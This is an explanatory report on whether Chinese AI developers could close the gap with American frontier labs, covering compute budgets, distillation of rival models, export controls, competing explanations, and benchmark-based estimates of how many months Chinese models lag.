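# Whether Chinese AI developers could catch up with more computing power, and what distillation contributes

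## How AI models are trained, and where compute and distillation come in

A handful of American companies make the most capable AI models at any time, known as the frontier. Chinese developers follow some months behind, with much less computing power, or compute. On 4 November 2026 Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, released its model Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download. According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), an American model had reached the same score only 64 days earlier. Yet companies like Moonshot often have around a tenth of the compute of a leading American developer. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two of Moonshot's Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined.

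What Moonshot could do with ten times the chips, and how it got this close without them, depend on what compute does at each step of building a model. Both also depend on two ways of getting by with less compute: better algorithms and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one.

### The developers

Seven Chinese developers come up again and again in this debate:

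- DeepSeek, an offshoot of a Hangzhou hedge fund, makes the V and R series. Its R1 model of January 2025 came out four months after OpenAI announced the first reasoning model.
- Moonshot AI makes Kimi.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes Qwen, a family with models of almost every size.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes GLM.
- MiniMax makes language models and the video generator Hailuo. Like Z.ai, it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and so had to disclose what it spends.
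- StepFun, a Shanghai start-up, makes the Step models.
- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes Doubao; its AI research team is called Seed.

On the American side there are five:

- Anthropic makes Claude.
- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models beneath it.
- Google makes Gemini, through its laboratory Google DeepMind.
- Meta makes Muse, and before that made Llama.
- xAI, now part of SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI, makes Grok.

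Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.7 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips. Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These are rough figures (the range for Google DeepMind is 1.0 to 2.5 million).

The two groups also differ in how they release their models. A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has adjusted. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Its developer need not release the training data or code, and usually doesn't. Most leading American models are closed, meaning that customers pay to use them over the internet but can't download the weights. Most leading Chinese models have been open-weight, with some exceptions. Understanding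 AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) noted that Alibaba kept its largest Qwen3 model closed.

Chinese companies that release their model weights do so to gain adoption, according to Chan (2026) in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. A free model that developers can adapt and run on their own machines spreads quickly, though the company gives up direct revenue. Several Chinese companies also followed DeepSeek's example after the success of R1, and Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek when it switched to open release. Open release also suits a company short of chips, since whoever downloads the model supplies the hardware to run it. The Chinese laboratories' motives are still not settled, however, and Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* quotes Ravid Shwartz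 Ziv, a Meta researcher, as saying "we honestly don't know why."

Chinese developers tend to publish technical reports along with their models' weights, so outsiders can estimate how much compute went into the models. Estimates for closed American models involve a lot more guessing.

### Pretraining and post-training

Training starts with pretraining. The developer collects an enormous body of text, code and other data and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. DeepSeek pretrained its largest V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The result is a base model, which contains a lot of knowledge about the world and can continue almost any text but is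 an unreliable assistant.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. It usually begins with fine-tuning on example requests paired with the kind of reply the developer wants. The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, often ones that a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that has to pass tests. Successful attempts receive a reward, and training makes whatever led to them more likely next time. This stage produced reasoning models, which write out step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer.

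According to the V4 report, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions, each with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then combined them by distillation, with the specialists as teachers and a single general model as the student. Distillation is therefore an ordinary part of how a developer trains its own models, separate from any use of a competitor's model.

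### Counting compute

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. A rule of thumb gives the total for a pretraining run:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in per token during training. About two (a multiplication and an addition) occur when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it.

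"Active" matters because most large Chinese models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of the network works on any one token. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) has 2.8 trillion parameters in all but uses 104 billion of them at a time. Its predecessor makes a convenient example. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, so

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

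The same calculation for the largest DeepSeek V4 model, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴, a little over three times as much. The rule leaves out post-training and the extra computation needed for very long documents, so it is useful mainly for order-of-magnitude comparisons.

Estimating the cost of a training run from its number of operations requires the chip's peak speed, the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and its hourly price. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses an Nvidia H800, which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. It assumes the chip achieves 15 to 35 per cent of that in pretraining and costs $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 25 per cent and $2 an hour, a run the size of Kimi K2's needs about 3.3 million chip-hours, or 2,000 chips for ten weeks, and costs roughly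 $7 million. This is an illustration, not Moonshot's actual bill, but if a pretraining run can cost so little, the billions that AI developers spend need another explanation.

### The four uses of compute

Pretraining is the first use of compute, and the one most people have in mind. With more compute, developers can pretrain a larger model, use more training data, or both.

The second is reinforcement learning, which needs compute for a different reason. The model has to make many attempts at each task before there is anything to reward. Generating those attempts makes up most of the cost, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in Interconnects, a newsletter on open models. When the tasks involve using a computer, each attempt also needs a safe place to run. Moonshot used 51 million small virtual machines for Kimi K3, according to codepointer's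 *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

The third use is experiments. Developers cannot tell on paper which ideas for a better training recipe will work, or which will keep working in a bigger model, so they test them in smaller runs first. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who described the purpose as being sure "you've algorithmically got the right thing" before the large spend. Defined broadly, experiment compute also includes compute for generating artificial training data and for models that are never released.

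This is where most research money goes. Denain and Wu compared each company's spending on research and development (R&D) compute with their own estimates of the cost of its final training runs, meaning the pretraining and post-training of models it released.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
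| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

On these figures, OpenAI spent 15 to 18 times as much as either Chinese company on the final runs that produce the models the public sees, and 24 to 41 times as much on everything else, including experiments. These ratios compare spending, and research chips sit idle more often than chips in a final run, so the gap in operations actually performed could be different.

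A follower that can see what worked at the frontier should be able to skip some experiments and put a larger share of its compute into final runs. MiniMax's share fits that idea, but it falls to about 12 per cent when its video models are left out of the final runs. Z.ai's share hardly fits. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right for estimates that cover three companies and have wide error bars.

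The fourth use of compute is serving users. Every answer to a customer takes compute, and reasoning models use more because they write so much before answering. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for serving its products. Chips that are answering customers can't run experiments at the same time, so a company with few chips can run short as soon as a product becomes popular. In July 2026, days after it announced Kimi K3, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because demand exceeded its capacity.

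### Why Chinese developers are short of chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them to China since October 2022, and it widened the rules a year later. Chan gives two aims for American policy: to keep US technology from strengthening the Chinese military, and to preserve the lead of American frontier models. Chan judges that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term by making large-scale compute harder to get. Compute is also short because Chinese-made chips are weaker and scarcer than Nvidia's, and because Chinese start-ups can raise far less capital than American ones. Washington has changed the rules repeatedly since 2022, and the changes can affect when developers release models. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relayed a Reuters report that Z.ai had postponed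 releases after its access to advanced chips shrank.

### Doing more with less

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

E = C × A

where C is the compute and A is the efficiency relative to some reference recipe. Doubling A is worth as much as doubling the number of chips.

Moonshot, for instance, reports that changes to the model's design, data and training recipe made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP with the new methods achieves what would have taken 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old ones. A competitor with ten times Moonshot's compute would see its lead in effective compute fall to four times if it kept the old methods, but would keep its tenfold lead if it adopted the same improvements. By Epoch AI's test, an efficiency gain helps Chinese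 developers catch up only if it benefits developers with fewer chips more than those with many.

The same essay names three ways a developer short of compute can become more efficient: inventing better methods, copying other developers' methods, or training on the outputs of other developers' models.

The third way is distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. Suppose the teacher is asked how many boxes of 12 eggs will last a cook 30 days at 5 eggs a day. It writes that the cook needs 150 eggs, that 150 divided by 12 is 12.5, and that the answer is 13 because shops do not sell half boxes. The developer adds the problem and the full working to the student's training data, then trains the student to reproduce the working token by token, just as in pretraining. The bare answer, 13, would have taught the student very little,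 because the method is in the working, including the need to round up. After a great many such examples, the student can often solve problems that the teacher never showed it.

Researchers also use "distillation" in a narrower sense, from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. In this sense, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. As Interconnects points out, companies that sell access to closed models do not reveal those probabilities, so outsiders can use only the text the models produce.

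American developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and nobody objects. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model, which the main American companies forbid in their terms of service. This appeals to Chinese developers because the teacher's owner has already paid for the experiments and reinforcement learning that made the teacher's reasoning good, and the student's developer pays only for the text. Interconnects calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute", and a particularly useful one for a company with more money than chips to spend it on. But a developer still needs its own or rented chips for reinforcement learning, because a model has to learn from its own attempts at that stage and a teacher's can't replace them.

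## Four answers to whether China can catch up, and who gives them

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that Chinese developers are short of chips, or that some Chinese researchers have trained models on the outputs of American ones. People disagree about how much each fact explains. Some think chips are the limit, so more of them would close most of the gap. Others think copying has closed the gap, and that Chinese models would fall back if it stopped. A third group gives most of the credit to Chinese engineers. And some senior people in Chinese AI worry that a follower can get close to the leader but never past it. These views overlap, and many people who hold them would gain if others believed them.

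### Chips are the limit

The argument rests on the past decade, when more compute fairly predictably made better models. Chinese developers have excellent researchers but lack compute. Good methods spread between companies in both directions, so neither side should keep a large lead in efficiency for long. On this view, the gap in capability will last about as long as the gap in chips, and with enough chips Chinese developers could compete at the frontier.

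Epoch AI, which sells neither chips nor models, reached a cautious version of this conclusion in April 2026. It found that a developer with a tenth of the compute probably could not make up the difference through invention, imitation and distillation. Only distillation seemed to favour the developer with less compute, and Epoch guessed, with low confidence, that it makes a tenfold gap several times smaller. If distillation made that developer's compute go five times as far, for example, it would still have only half the effective compute of its rival.

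Epoch also thinks the compute gap has not changed much over the years, and that this is why the capability gap hasn't either. The evidence for this is thin because it covers individual training runs rather than whole compute budgets, and because some of the biggest runs produced models that Epoch suspects were inefficient for their size, such as xAI's Grok 4. Epoch doubts the gap will narrow much in the next two or three years. After that, it thinks the outcome will depend on export rules, smuggling, rented chips and China's own chip production, and it does not rule out another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

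Anthropic is much more confident. Its *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible futures. In one, the US government tightens the chip rules and stops Chinese developers from distilling American models. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing. In the other, the government leaves the gaps open or loosens the rules, and Chinese models stay close. Anthropic believes that without export controls, China would already have had everything it needed to match or beat American AI.

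Anthropic argues that clever methods can't replace chips, because better algorithms are "both a function and a multiplier of compute". Developers with more chips can run more experiments, so they find more of these algorithms, and they then have more chips to run them on. Anthropic expects this feedback loop to strengthen as AI models do more of the research. It also cites a projection, based on company plans, that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027.

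Anthropic competes with Chinese developers for customers, and the policies it asks for would hold them back. It warns in the introduction that China could overtake America, but its scenarios support a narrower claim. In the detailed version of the bad scenario, with looser chip rules and continued distillation, Chinese models are still a few months behind in 2028, roughly where Anthropic puts them today.

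Chinese executives have made the same complaint about chips. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates a summit that Z.ai and Tsinghua University held in Beijing on 10 January 2026. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated there that the US had ten to a hundred times as much compute as China. Lin was more struck that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of compute into research for the next generation of models, while Alibaba used most of its own to deliver what customers needed. Lin put the chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years at 20 per cent, and called even that very optimistic.

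DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, appears to have gone further, attributing every difference with the United States, in talent and applications as well as models, to computing power. The Yicai journalist Zhang Yushuo quotes minutes of his remarks in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) dates the remarks to an investor meeting in May 2026, a record of which leaked on 23 July. The minutes put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, with about a twentieth of their compute. They also put the largest current models at roughly 800 billion active parameters, about ten times as many as China's most advanced models use. DeepSeek could not afford to train a model that size even if it spent all its new funding on compute.

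Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes. Fortune (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek had paused a further fundraising round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online accounts of the meeting. This is weak evidence that the leak was real, but Bloomberg had not verified it either. A founder asking investors for money to buy chips also has an obvious reason to tell them that a shortage of chips is holding the company back. And DeepSeek reportedly aims to cut its lag to between three and six months while the restrictions on chips continue, which fits badly with the idea that compute explains everything.

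Liang had already said in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. He also estimated that the best Chinese work needed twice the compute to get the same result because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice as much again because it used data less well, for a total of four times the compute. A developer with a tenth of the chips and a quarter of the efficiency would have a fortieth of the effective compute. The estimate predates the models that made DeepSeek famous, but it shows that Chinese developers, commonly seen as unusually efficient, had to catch up on efficiency too.

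### Copying has closed the gap

If compute matters this much, Chinese developers should be further behind than they are. Some people think copying makes up the difference, because American companies sell access to their best models and, with it, the results of their research. A former Alibaba engineer described the appeal in a November 2026 Reuters investigation, which The Straits Times published as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. He or she said a team can query an American model once, keep the useful answer and train on it repeatedly. On this view, Chinese models are close because they draw on American ones, and they would fall further behind if American companies could cut them off.

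A US official told Reuters that the US government regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Commerce Department officials had raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete promises. US authorities made their accusations public in September.

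Anthropic belongs in both this camp and the previous one, but it lists more causes. It cites Chinese developers' talent, the chips they smuggle or rent abroad, their distillation of American models, and their use of those models as research tools. An engineer who uses Claude to find a fault in training code, for example, works faster without distilling anything. Anthropic's forecast of a 12 to 24 month lead assumes that governments cut off access to both the chips and the models, so Anthropic gives no estimate of how much distillation alone contributes.

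The case that distillation explains Chinese developers' progress rests largely on ruling out other explanations, so it depends on how accurately those other factors are estimated. If Chinese developers have more chips than outsiders think, or use them better, distillation explains less of their progress. Anthropic itself notes that distilling effectively takes a minimum amount of compute, so tighter chip rules could weaken distillation too.

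Anthropic has an interest in this dispute, since it says it is a victim of distillation and wants Congress to make clear that the practice is illegal. Chinese models that stay close behind American ones also make Washington's chip controls look like a failure, unless something illegitimate explains how they kept up. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, objects to Anthropic being the one to complain. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he points out that the company recently paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations that it had pirated half a million books. This is a fair point about hypocrisy, but it has no bearing on how much Chinese developers learned from Claude.

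### Chinese engineering has closed the gap

Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that the American assessment was wrong. They said distillation was one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both are close to companies that face possible sanctions over distillation, so they have a reason to play it down.

The argument also has support beyond their own claims. Distillation can improve a model only so far, and the developer must still do its own reinforcement learning. Chinese companies publish many of their methods, which American researchers have recognised as real advances. If both points hold, engineering must account for a good part of the progress.

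Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, made this case to Congress in April 2026 and gave examples. DeepSeek found a less computationally demanding form of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others, and Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot built another form that handles up to a million tokens with far fewer computing resources. Alibaba and Moonshot have pursued quantization, which stores a model's parameters in fewer bits to save memory, though some researchers have found that Alibaba's Qwen models lose quality at very low precision. American companies work on all this too, but Chan considers it much more central to Chinese research, largely out of necessity.

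Lin Junyang made a similar point at the Beijing summit. Lin said that teams with many chips sometimes seem, to those with few, to waste them on training things that turn out to be useless. A team with few chips has to design its algorithms and computing systems to fit each other, which a team with many has little incentive to do.

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and worked on the open model Olmo 3, also doubts that distillation was crucial to the Chinese laboratories' post-training, let alone that its contribution can be converted into months of lag. Turning a teacher model's outputs into useful training data is a research problem, and the wrong outputs can make a student model worse. Lambert thinks scarcity has probably made Chinese laboratories slightly more efficient, but he calls the claim that they are substantially more efficient misleading. He also thinks their approach to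 benchmarks makes them look a bit closer to the frontier than they are. Lambert has a stake in this, since developers of open models such as Olmo also train on other models' outputs, and a broad ban on distillation could affect them.

The newsletter Interconnected argues instead that some Chinese companies distil because they are short of data. American developers can pay specialist firms for examples written and checked by software engineers or consultants, but China has no comparable industry. One laboratory that tried Chinese suppliers found the quality too poor to justify the effort. Companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance can draw on data from their other businesses, but independent start-ups cannot, so they distil. On this view, ending distillation would set a few of them back only temporarily, because a data industry is far easier to build than advanced chipmaking machines.

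This account drew on visits to most of the leading Chinese laboratories, including three that Anthropic had accused of distillation. At the time, Anthropic had named only independent start-ups. It has since accused Alibaba, which has about as much business data as any company in China, of the largest known campaign. A shortage of data may therefore explain part of the practice, but if Anthropic's accusation is right, companies with plenty of data evidently find it worthwhile too.

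In a related argument about hardware, Nvidia says that American chip controls strengthen its Chinese rivals by giving them customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. The company has a clear interest in this argument because the controls reduce its sales, but Chan, who supports some controls, partly agrees. Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023. By 2025 Chinese chips made up 41 per cent of it, and about half of those were Huawei's. Chan thinks the controls may speed up Chinese chipmaking over a longer period because they push developers and chipmakers to work together.

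Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls began and that the results still fall far short of Nvidia's. Chinese chipmakers may be winning their home market even as the country's total supply of compute falls further behind. Which of these matters more depends on how soon AI becomes decisive. Ding, who has studied more than ten earlier technologies with similarly wide uses, argues that they took decades to change economies and armies. If AI takes that long, a lead of a year or two is worth less, and the downside of pushing China to build its own chips is greater. Ding acknowledges that AI could bring these changes sooner if it speeds up its own development.

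### Followers can close in but not pass

ByteDance has more money, staff and chips than Moonshot or DeepSeek, and its founder, Zhang Yiming, has forbidden its researchers to distil outside models. The fullest account of the ban, by the journalist Luo Yihang of the Chinese outlet Guixinren, relies on anonymous people familiar with the company's discussions. Pekingnology summarises it in *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern*.

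In April 2023, after some engineers had used text generated by OpenAI's GPT models in research on a smaller model, ByteDance introduced checks on such use and barred GPT's output from its training data. It later tested samples of its models' answers for similarity to GPT's, partly to find out whether the people who prepared training data had been secretly using GPT.

Researchers at ByteDance's Seed laboratory then tried at least three times to get the rule relaxed. The first attempt came after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Seed's researchers believed they had talent and computing power comparable to DeepSeek's but had produced nothing that reasoned as well, and some suspected that DeepSeek had learned from American models. They proposed adding answers from leading closed models to their own training data, and management refused.

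They tried again around the start of 2026, when American developers were installing large numbers of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies could not buy. Seed's researchers argued that if the laboratory was short of compute, it could use better data to avoid using scarce chips to explore every path itself. The idea was gaining support in the laboratory, but management still did not approve it.

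Kimi K3 escalated the dispute in July 2026, because a much smaller company had made a model that competed with the best American ones and Seed had not. This time the researchers offered, as a compromise, to distil only open-weight models, which they could run on ByteDance's own servers without fake accounts and with less legal risk. Zhang rejected this too. He had told the team several times, "We can accept being temporarily behind, but do not distill." Seed then explicitly banned its staff from distilling open-weight models, including Kimi K3, and began using technical checks to trace violations. Staff may still distil ByteDance's own models into one another.

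Reports differ on Zhang's reasons. People close to the company told The Information, an American technology news site, that one reason was ByteDance's long trouble with the US government over TikTok. Luo's sources gave TikTok "almost zero" weight and said that Zhang wanted Seed to develop frontier intelligence on its own. The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation The Paper reports* cites the Chinese outlet The Paper for a long-term motive. Zhang thinks distillation hinders real breakthroughs and tempts developers to chase leaderboard rankings, according to that report. LatePost, another Chinese outlet, paraphrased the argument as saying that distillation copies what Claude can already do, so at best it lets a follower keep closing the gap, and it makes overtaking difficult. The passage was translated by AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI.

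The Next Web's *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* points out that a 2023 rule can't have been a response to sanctions that Washington first threatened in 2026. But TikTok had been under political pressure in the United States for years, so the rule could still have reflected caution about Washington in general. Zhang's refusal of the compromise is better evidence for the long-term motive, because running another company's open-weight model at home carries little risk. It isn't conclusive, because the White House had just accused Moonshot of using an Anthropic model to train Kimi K3, and a company worried about American regulators might not want K3's outputs in its training data either.

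The ban has hurt ByteDance's language models. At a company meeting on 6 August 2026, chief executive Liang Rubo told staff that they had fallen further behind the leading foreign ones, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Accepts AI Gap, Sticks With In-House Models* (2026). He said the company's Doubao app was still competitive and its video generator was at the frontier. Smaller Chinese companies with less compute have overtaken ByteDance in language models, which counts against the view that chips explain everything and fits the view that copying matters most. But ByteDance is only one company, it uses many of its chips to serve an app with 345 million monthly users, and management choices could explain much of the difference. It may also want its staff and investors to believe that it fell behind by choice.

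Other Chinese founders had voiced the underlying worry before Zhang's ban became public. In the 2024 interview, Liang Wenfeng said that people often described China as a year or two behind, but "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation". Unless that changed, he said, China would always be a follower. At the Beijing summit in January 2026, Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, said that the gap with the United States might still be widening. Chinese success with open models had made people feel good, he said, but the Americans kept most of their models closed, so comparisons among open models flattered China. Z.ai had just listed its shares, and Tang had little to gain commercially from saying this.

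The argument behind these remarks is that an imitator learns what already works, after the leader has moved on. To pass the leader, it would have to find something new, which takes research that may fail. A company that can get good results quickly by following has little reason to pay for such research, and Chinese companies face fierce competition that rewards speed. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, said at the same summit that Chinese teams can reproduce something within months once somebody has shown it is possible, but that too few of them will work on problems that may have no solution. AI Under Heaven compares this to the Soviet chip industry, which copied American designs exactly and so could not get past second place.

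The comparison is overdone, as the newsletter's own list of original Chinese work partly shows. Yao himself thought the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in three to five years was quite high, because Chinese manufacturers of electric cars and other goods had begun by copying and gone on to do better. Lambert rejects any strict rule that a student model can't beat its teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was once ahead of its larger Opus model, partly, he thinks, because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well. He thinks overtaking another company's frontier model that way is unlikely but not impossible. Imitation could also be a stage in which a company builds skills and revenue before taking larger risks.

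### Where the answers conflict

The four views make different predictions about what would happen if one thing changed and the rest stayed the same.

| View | If Chinese developers had as much compute as American ones | If they could no longer distil American models |
|---|---|---|
| Chips are the limit | Most of the gap would close | The gap would widen, because their compute would go less far |
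| Copying has closed the gap | They would depend less on copying | They would fall well behind |
| Engineering has closed the gap | Good methods would go much further | Some would suffer a temporary setback |
| Followers can't pass | They would draw closer but not lead | They would lose ground at first, and might become more original |

Several of these predictions can be true together. Anthropic thinks that chips limit Chinese developers and that copying eases that limit. Lambert thinks highly of Chinese engineers, yet expects restrictions on chip sales to matter far more than restrictions on distillation. Liang has blamed both a lack of chips and a habit of imitation, and Lin's account of how American companies use their compute suggests how the two might be connected. Research into new ideas needs chips that Alibaba was using to serve customers, so a lack of spare compute may partly explain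 the apparent lack of originality.

The direct conflict is between those who credit copying and those who credit engineering, because they are dividing up the same progress. Five questions of fact would help to settle that dispute and the others:

- How long is the lag? The DeepSeek minutes put it at 12 to 18 months, while Kimi K3.1 Pro matched an American model's score on one index after 64 days. If the longer figure is closer to the truth, neither copying nor engineering has as much to explain.
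- How much compute do Chinese developers have, including smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad? Lin's range alone runs from a tenth of the American total to a hundredth.
- How far can better algorithms replace scale? Anthropic expects the developer with more chips to find more of them, and Chan sees shortage as the spur.
- What would extra compute buy? New chips might go to research, or they might go straight to customers who are already waiting. ByteDance's experience suggests that having more chips than a rival isn't enough.
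- What does distillation transfer? A student might gain only the skills its teacher already has, as Zhang fears, or it might gain a better starting point for reinforcement learning of its own.

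## How far behind Chinese models are, and how the lag is measured

To express a lag in months, testers first run many models on the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that they can mark, and combine the results into one score per model. They then look back for the first day on which a frontier model had at least the follower's score:

lag = today's date − date on which a frontier model first reached the follower's score

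Raschka does this with the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on it. Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level on 1 September 2026, so Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because no stronger open-weight model had come out in those 29 days.

The lag grows by a day every day and drops when the follower releases a better model. If a company releases a model every 120 days, and each is 64 days behind when it appears, the company's lag will range from 64 to 184 days and average 124. Lags measured on release days are lower than averages over a whole period because the follower is closest to the leader on those days.

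A lag in time also doesn't show how many points ahead the leader is. On 3 December the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points, 31 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Claude had scored 340 or 400, Kimi would still have been 93 days behind. A month of lag is also a larger gap in points when the frontier moves fast. On a different index, Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A four-month lag is a gap of nearly 5 points at the faster pace and 2 at the slower.

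### Estimates of overall capability

That second index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale, so Epoch AI can compare old and new models even after the older tests have become too easy. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and calculated how much earlier the best closed model had been about as good. The average lag was four months.

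Four months is the low end of what Epoch's data support, because Epoch used a generous definition of "about as good". To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated all the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's rate of 14 points a year.

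The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, got a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest V4 model. CAISI (2026) ran it on nine benchmarks in five fields and combined the results with item response theory, a method from school testing. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task together:

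probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI scores models on a scale where every 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would have 14 times the odds of success and succeed about 93 per cent of the time. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 matched models that were only two months old.

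CAISI's scores show where the difference comes from:

| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
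| FrontierScience | Public | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Three school mathematics contests | Public | 96–97% | 92–95% | 96–100% |

V4 beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics and on one of the science tests. Most of its deficit came from three harder tests, and its developer could not have trained on the questions in PortBench.

CAISI tested Z.ai's new model in July, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai had said the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, both much newer than GPT-5.2. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but it scored 42 per cent on PortBench, against 61 per cent for Opus 4.8.

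Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. For each of 17 benchmarks, Ihle counted the months between the first closed model to pass a given score and the first open model to do so.

### Hacking, where Kimi K3 fell well short

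*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the lag in hacking skill only. Models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, graded from novice to expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model released five months before it.

AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. From these results, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. V4 did worse on the network than that range implies, since it fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older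 and was not at the frontier even when it was released.

AISI gives less weight to the network results because they come from only a few simulations. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. Barry's later piece for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, 6-7 months behind, at the top of AISI's range.

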